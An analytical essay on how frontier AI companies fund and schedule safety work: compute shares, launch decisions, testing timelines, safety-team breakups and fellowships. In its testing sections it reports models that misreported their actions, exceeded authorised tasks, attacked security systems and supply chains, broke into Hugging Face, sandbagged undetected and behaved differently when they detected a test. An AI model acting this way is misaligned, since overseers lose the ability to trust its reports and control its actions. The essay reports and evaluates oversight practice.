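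Moving compute away from capability research might cause only a short delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reuses a scenario from his paper on races, where a company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In this scenario, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and the supply of chips keeps growing. Halving capability research from 50% to 25% of compute therefore delays the arrival of expert-beating AI by only 4.1 months. If safety research already has about 15% of compute, giving it one more percentage point from capability research delays that arrival by about three days.

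Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but a company could do the same calculation with its own data. It might find that extra chips help safety research less than its safety team hopes. Gan assumes that doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how to steer such a system or stop it from going rogue. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there.

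Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. They said that its share of the quarterly budget was far smaller and that executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

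The team did produce some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

By then the team had lost Sutskever, its strongest advocate. In November, as a member of OpenAI's board, he had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. He never went back to work at OpenAI, although he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its compute.

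Leike resigned in the same week that Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute over the previous few months. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the group and would reassign them within the company.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the compute problems grew worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. One disagreed, saying that they had affected the team from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if early problems later grew worse. If the problems began only after the attempt to dismiss Altman, that conflict may explain them better than OpenAI's ordinary incentives do. If executives were already refusing the team chips before then, the pledge was weak even when the team had a powerful advocate in the chief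 scientist, who led it. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, so readers can't judge who was best placed to know.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public reply and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a reasonable view of which research deserves compute, since tests on a real model can show that a theory is wrong, but the Superalignment team also ran experiments. As Kahn quotes it, the reply doesn't mention compute or explain why OpenAI had promised the team so much of it ten months earlier.

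Almost two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is consistent with what Kahn's sources said, although they gave no exact share. The age of the hardware matters because if the oldest chips did a third as much computing as the average chip, 2% of the chips would provide only about 0.7% of the computing.

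When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Taken literally, this was wrong, because OpenAI was advertising jobs in misalignment research in 2026. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a much vaguer commitment than its 2023 pledge.

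### How 20% could shrink to 0.2%

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% or 5% every year for four years. It could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept adding more. Call the amount it had secured 100 units, and suppose that the total it uses triples every year:

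| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Safety share if the team gets 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Safety share if it gets 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Safety share if it gets 1.5 units a year, then 15.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If OpenAI gave the team 5 units a year, it would deliver all 20 units over four years, but the team would get only 0.2% of the company's compute in the fourth year. The 20 units would be 0.5% of the 4,000 that OpenAI used over the four years. A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have required 800 units, 40 times as much.

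An AI company's computing power could plausibly triple in a year. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Its computing power may be growing faster than its spending, because a dollar usually buys more computing each year.

The vague wording also makes it harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Giving the team 1–2% in the first year could have been consistent with the promise if most of the compute was to come in the fourth. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, and nobody seems to have reported that it gave the rest of the promised compute to other safety researchers. If OpenAI had promised a share of each quarter's budget, the team would have known within three months whether the company was keeping its promise.

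### Anthropic's measured safety share

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety, which Infobae describes as work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The research and development total excludes chips that were serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

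News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes it as safety's share of the compute used in research that AI carried out, as do Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

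Soni's description is almost certainly right. Two other outlets agree with it, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are shares of compute used for safety. But the range is misleading, because 6% is already the average for all research, including research done by AI. Ghaffary's wording also suggests that the total is all of Anthropic's compute and that safety research is monitoring. The figure to quote is 6% of AI research compute.

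Safety received a larger share of the research compute that AI agents used than of the rest. If agents used a quarter of the total, for example, safety would have received 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. This may be because the agents' projects include fewer of the huge training runs that use most of a company's chips, but Anthropic's reported figures don't establish the reason.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative. Soni reports that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted the compute as capability research. That rule is stricter than one might expect from a company measuring itself, but Anthropic still had to judge which projects helped safety more than capability.

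The sample also covers only a week, so a large training run in mid-July would have lowered the safety share, and a gap between runs would have raised it. It excludes any compute Anthropic moved to safety later in the year. The examples of safety work don't include the chips that monitor Anthropic's agents. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor measurements like these. It expects the numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

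Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with the share of compute OpenAI promised or the share it gave. Anthropic's figure covers safety research across the whole company in 2026, as a share of research compute. The OpenAI figures cover one team in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had other safety researchers.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus gives a broader view of where its compute goes, because it reports how much the company spent on compute and how much it spent serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware used those accounts to estimate the split for the first half of 2026:

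| Use | Spending | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

Gan uses the same accounts when he writes that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes free users and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so not all of it went to making models stronger. The accounts don't list safety research separately, so they don't show how much of the spending it received.

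If safety received 6% of the 66%, its share of all compute would be about 4%. This estimate combines the accounts with the July measurement and assumes that the July week was typical. It probably overstates the share a little because the 66% includes everyday internal use.

Even 4% can be a lot of money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A 4% share would have given safety research about $400 million for those three months, more than the rough annual cost of all safety staff outside the frontier companies.

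The accounts also suggest that requests tied to revenue don't always win. Paying customers used at most 44% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Their share fell even though they wanted more than Anthropic could supply, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Anthropic's leaders evidently expected more from future models than from the sales they were giving up. A safety team at Anthropic therefore probably competes for chips mainly with capability researchers rather than product teams.

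Gan uses the 73% figure to ask whether extra chips for safety research should come from capability research or from serving customers. Either choice hurts customers, since slowing capability research delays better models. But taking one percentage point of compute from a large research effort slows it less than taking one from a small effort. Gan calculates that when capability research has more than about 64% of compute, taking chips from it hurts customers less than taking chips from serving them, even if customers could use all of its chips once the research finished. He concludes that Anthropic's capability research is above that threshold.

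The published figures are too coarse to establish that conclusion. Subtracting free access from the 73% leaves 66%, and subtracting the estimated 4% for safety leaves 62%, which is below Gan's threshold of 64%. Subtracting everyday internal use would lower the figure further. But the estimate for free access is a maximum, so capability research might still be above the threshold.

### Whether other companies publish comparable figures

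OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) don't seem to have published measurements of what share of their compute goes to safety, so there is no way to tell whether Anthropic's 6% is high or low for the industry. Outsiders can estimate only each company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research and for running models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

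Even the total compute available to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is hard to estimate. Their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, and Epoch AI points out that the frontier labs get only part of that capacity. Knowing how many chips Google or Meta owns is therefore little help in estimating how much compute its AI researchers have, and even less in estimating how much goes to safety research.

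The closest figure for OpenAI comes from an Epoch AI estimate, summarised by Longterm Wiki, that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Of that, $5 billion (about 71%) went to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. The 71% isn't quite comparable to Anthropic's 73%, because OpenAI's $2 billion includes the cost of running ChatGPT for free users. The estimate also has no separate figure for safety.

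In November 2026, OpenAI published internal data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed the release and noted that it put OpenAI at a real disadvantage by giving competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Outsiders can use perplexity to track how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but not to find out how many chips its safety researchers have.

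## Release deadlines and who can stop a launch

A safety team with plenty of chips can still run out of time. Its best chance to change a particular model comes between the end of training and the launch, when customers and investors may already expect the model by a certain date.

### From a finished model to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, staff run automated tests on a candidate for release to see whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. They test a version that almost never refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

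Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model is below the danger thresholds, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies and tests by outside experts. If the model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report describing the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development too.

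A fixed launch date squeezes some of these steps more than others. Suppose a company allows 30 days between the finished model and the launch, but the model arrives ten days late and the date doesn't move:

| Step | Days planned | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 5 | 5 |
| Outside testing | 10 | 3 |
| Fixing problems | 7 | 7 |
| Testing the fixes | 5 | 2 |
| Reports and decision | 3 | 3 |

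If outside testers run 100 tasks a day and the model does something dangerous in one task in 200, they have less than a 1% chance of missing it in ten days of testing and a 22% chance in three. If the fix then fails completely, they have a 37% chance of missing the failure in two days of retesting and an 8% chance in five. More chips would let them run more tasks a day, but wouldn't help human experts think of new attacks faster.

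OpenAI says in the framework that it needs automated tests partly because it now releases models more often. It checks those tests with occasional deeper studies, and treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Who can delay or block a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

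OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to the earlier document for how the company makes deployment decisions.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. The clause still gives competitors some influence over how careful OpenAI has to be. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or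 reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying a model that required a formal assessment. Requiring the officer's approval gave someone responsible for safety something close to a veto, but the officer was Jared Kaplan, a cofounder with a founder's stake in the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

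Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework required the company to argue in writing that the risks were acceptable before releasing a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. An "appropriate" governance body had to approve that argument, but outsiders can't tell from that wording who could refuse.

In all three arrangements, executives or directors who are also responsible for the business make the final decision. They can still refuse to launch, but a safety researcher who wants them to refuse has to persuade them before the launch date.

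### Short and contested tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. One person told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

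Testing of GPT-4o extended beyond the single week. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that outside experts had access to various versions from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. Their work continued until late June, more than a month after the model's public release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it also said that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates.

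The known test periods vary a good deal:

| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These figures come from miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model and checked only some of them. METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The testing periods don't shrink steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. Companies don't disclose the period for many models, but every listed period is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests.

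Twelve days before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received a first version to test. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this itself and released the model anyway.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not verify that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had addressed a problem with them, and that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity attempt to get round its cyber safeguards. That may well be true, but the evidence came from a testing campaign that OpenAI ran, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

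### What testers could conclude about GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

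OpenAI's and AISI's test results are hard to reconcile. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. AISI looked for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of simulated runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra took an action after reasoning that it was out of bounds.

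Both results could be correct, because the tasks were different. AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so 29.2% isn't an estimate of what customers would see. AISI also cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. That possibility weakens OpenAI's reassuring result too, because a model might behave better than usual when it detects a test.

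A good safety score is also harder to interpret than a bad one because the model may be hiding what it can do. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Testers who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability now have to show that it isn't hiding one, which takes time. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, reports that Apollo had roughly three days with Astra.

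### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but didn't name them. The model didn't always report its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorised task without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

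The news reports don't identify who made the decision. The framework gave that decision to the chief executive or someone he designated, so Jain's public role doesn't show that safety staff overruled anyone. They may have recommended shelving the model to executives who already agreed.

OpenAI hasn't said how much the cancellation cost. It lost an October launch and a model that, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, was less prone to stopping before it finished a complex task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It will also reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so much of the training wasn't wasted.

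This is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at a frontier company, even at an awkward moment. It is weaker evidence that safety takes priority over commercial interests, because stopping the launch largely served both. A coding agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe for everyone else.

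OpenAI has also delayed a model without such pressure. In July 2025 it postponed a publicly downloadable model a few days before its planned launch to run more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) notes that this was the second delay. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which made waiting more valuable.

### What happens when companies break up safety teams

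Besides the Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the other members to different teams. Brundage wrote that OpenAI, other frontier companies and the world were not ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said he left to publish more freely and be more independent. Critics took the closure as proof that OpenAI had stopped caring about readiness, but Brundage didn't claim that.

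Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Meta said it wanted to bring them closer to the products and that they would continue to work on responsible AI.

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team during wider job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, a Microsoft executive told the team that senior leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". The recording is unusually direct evidence of schedule pressure. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had added people doing such work in product teams.

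A similar dispute arose in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether it still counts as a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had a view of all the risks. Yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months later, so the new arrangement didn't stop it from acting on bad results.

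Moving safety staff into product groups can increase their influence. They hear about a feature while it is still easy to change, and engineers who work with them every day are more likely to listen. A separate team may not learn of a model until the launch date is fixed. In the interviews discussed earlier, ethics staff and product managers described this kind of isolation.

When a company moves safety researchers into product teams, the danger is that someone whose own manager has to meet a launch date will decide whether they get promoted. To judge such a reorganisation, an outsider would want to know who sets the researchers' pay, whether they can still take a concern past the product manager, and how often they have changed a launch since the move. Companies rarely publish any of this, so an announcement that a safety team has closed, or that its people are now "embedded", is weak evidence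 that safety staff have gained or lost influence.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't accuse Anthropic of releasing a particular model too early or skipping a particular test.

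Two days later, the economist Zoë Hitzig explained in the New York Times why she had left OpenAI. The company had begun testing ads in ChatGPT, and she feared it would come under growing pressure to exploit what people had confided in the chatbot. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's stated principles. OpenAI said ads would not influence the chatbot's answers.

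News reports often presented the two departures together as warnings from AI safety insiders, and some commentators inferred that safety staff were losing arguments about dangerous models. Hitzig's complaint was about how a business model changes a company's incentives over time. It supports the general argument about commercial pressure but did not concern pre-release testing. Sharma did not specify the kind of pressure he meant, so his letter is equally consistent with pressure to launch and with other kinds.

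Resignations are also a biased sample. A company with 200 safety staff and 10% annual turnover would lose 20 a year even if all of them approved of its decisions. If one departing employee published a warning, newspapers would write about that person rather than the others. People who stay because they think their work is effective seldom announce it. Resignations can also understate criticism, since unvested equity keeps some critics in their jobs and others leave without saying anything publicly. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how often its safety staff recommended a delay and what its leaders then did.

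### A launch that engineers tried to stop

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is one of the best-documented cases of managers overriding a safety recommendation. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The evening before the launch, the company advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had launched. NASA officials objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred without NASA. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its advice. Challenger launched at about 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

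The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that NASA's ambitious flight schedule had put pressure on the whole programme. The officials who gave final approval didn't know that the contractor Thiokol had first advised against the launch. The engineers also had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. An AI tester with three days and an ambiguous result could easily be in the same position. OpenAI's framework guards against part of this problem by requiring a written recommendation, and OpenAI employees can ask for a summary.

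In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely despite it. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. On her account, removing the deadline wouldn't have been enough to prevent the accident. AI companies could fall into the same habit if they repeatedly release models that misbehaved in tests and no disaster follows.

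The comparison fails in several ways. Thiokol's engineers could name a part that might fail and explain how, while AI testers often can't say how a worrying result would lead to harm. Waiting for a warmer day would have made the joints safer, but nobody knows how many more weeks of testing would make a model safe. A company can release a model to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which NASA couldn't do with a shuttle in flight. But an AI model can do damage before anyone launches it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face during a test.

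## Paying more for safety work

If companies reward products more than safety, an obvious remedy is to pay more for safety work. Employers can raise salaries, donors can fund fellowships, grants and prizes, and boards can tie executives' bonuses to safety results. Few of those who provide the extra money have tried to find out what people would have done without it, which is necessary to know whether any of this works.

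### Higher salaries outside the companies

Better pay should help nonprofits and government institutes hire and keep experienced researchers. METR has tried to match company salaries. The UK's AI Security Institute has added a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. Neither seems to have published figures on whether fewer people left or more accepted offers as a result.

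A general pay rise is expensive because most of it goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $300,000 each and raises them all to $400,000. The extra $2 million a year could have paid for six more researchers at the old salary. The rise is worthwhile only if it attracts or keeps people who contribute more than those six would have.

Critics of higher pay also worry that it attracts people who care less about the goal. Experiments with public-service jobs have had conflicting results. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that advertised the same jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher wage attracted more able applicants, who were no less inclined towards public service, and made people more likely to accept an offer.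 Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied recruitment for a new community health job in Uganda. When advertisements led people to expect higher earnings, more people applied, but fewer of the most socially motivated people did, and they were the ones who stayed longest and performed best.

Deserranno argues that high pay made an unfamiliar job look less like a way of helping others. This is probably less of a risk for a well-known safety organisation, because applicants already know its purpose. But both experiments involved modestly paid local jobs, so they are only a rough guide to how researchers would choose between jobs paying $300,000 and $500,000.

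### What fellowships have achieved

Safety fellowships pay people for a few months while they do research under an experienced mentor. They are meant to bring in talented people who would otherwise work on something else or couldn't afford to retrain.

MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the largest fellowships, had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years and says about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a similar programme in Berkeley, claims the same for over 80% of its first cohort.

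Alumni surveys give only a rough idea of how many alumni go on to work on AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of 72 respondents were working on alignment or on ways to control AI systems. But only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did such work, to 90%, if all of them did.

MATS treats its 2025 survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to answer. Respondents mentioned improved research or technical skill 32 times, and a stronger CV, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times in total. If the main benefit is help in getting hired, and the field has fewer jobs than fellows, some fellows get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

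Fellows who stayed on after the main programme had less impressive results. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 17% had not found work. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. The employment percentages are all close to multiples of one eighteenth, so the group may have been as small as 18 people.

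None of these figures has a comparison group. People who apply for a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, and many would do so without it. Suppose 80% of fellows enter the field, but so do 60% of equally good applicants who just missed a place. The programme would then have changed the careers of one fellow in five. The summer 2026 stipend and compute budget was $27,000 per fellow, so each additional researcher would cost $135,000, not counting housing, staff and mentors' time. If 75% of the unsuccessful applicants entered the field, the cost would be $540,000.

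MATS could find out which figure is closer to the truth. Its mentors rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. Following applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a few years would show how much a place matters.

### Whether company fellowships are a form of recruitment

Anthropic began its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10–15 people. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. One fellow developed a method for blocking a whole class of attacks on a model's safeguards from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic used it in its own safeguards. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety.

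Anthropic's fellowship programme would make sense as recruitment alone. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, which comes to about $127,000 per fellow over four months. If 35% of fellows join the company, Anthropic spends about $360,000 for each recruit, close to the lowest annual salary in its 2026 listing for alignment researchers. It also gets a four-month trial of every fellow, and research from those it doesn't hire.

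The programme can still help safety research, since the recruits went into safety jobs and Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows find safety work elsewhere. But the company may get first choice of people whom nonprofits and governments also need, and fellows may prefer questions their likely employer wants answered. Few alumni of MATS, which is independent of the companies, seem to have moved into capability research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three who said they worked on capabilities, two of them in pre-training at Anthropic.

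In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in grants. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced awards of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships for graduate students. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, so the money could have brought newcomers into the field. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and doesn't seem to have reported what the recipients went on to do.

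OpenAI (2026) later announced a pilot Safety Fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get mentors and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* contrasted the announcement with OpenAI's record of closing safety teams, including its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Without internal access, fellows can do useful research but can't replace employees who test models before launch.

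| Programme | Places | Stipend | Compute | Where participants went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 120 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $12,000 | About 80% of all MATS alumni work in safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | over 200 since early 2025 | $3,850 a week for 4 months | about $15,000 a month | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI student fellowships, 2023–2024 | no public figure | $75,000 for a year | $75,000, including research costs | No public figure |
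| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–2027 | no public figure | monthly, amount not announced | model credits and other support | Still running |

### Grants, mentors and compute

Grants are meant to let established researchers take on safety questions without changing employers. The largest recent programme is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with partners. It has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and funded 60 of more than 800 applications in fields as varied as mathematics and economics. Four AI companies and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. In a recent round, it chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

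The number of applications suggests that many researchers would do more safety work if someone paid for it, though some applicants may have relabelled existing research to qualify for the money. The programmes could check for this by comparing what applicants who won funding and those who narrowly missed it publish over the next few years.

More money doesn't help if there are too few good mentors. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so a higher stipend alone would bring in more applicants for the same places. But mentoring may be a good use of researchers' time. If each fellow takes three hours of a mentor's week for 12 weeks, 120 fellows use 4,320 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. If the programme produced even a few additional researchers, their work would make up for that time.

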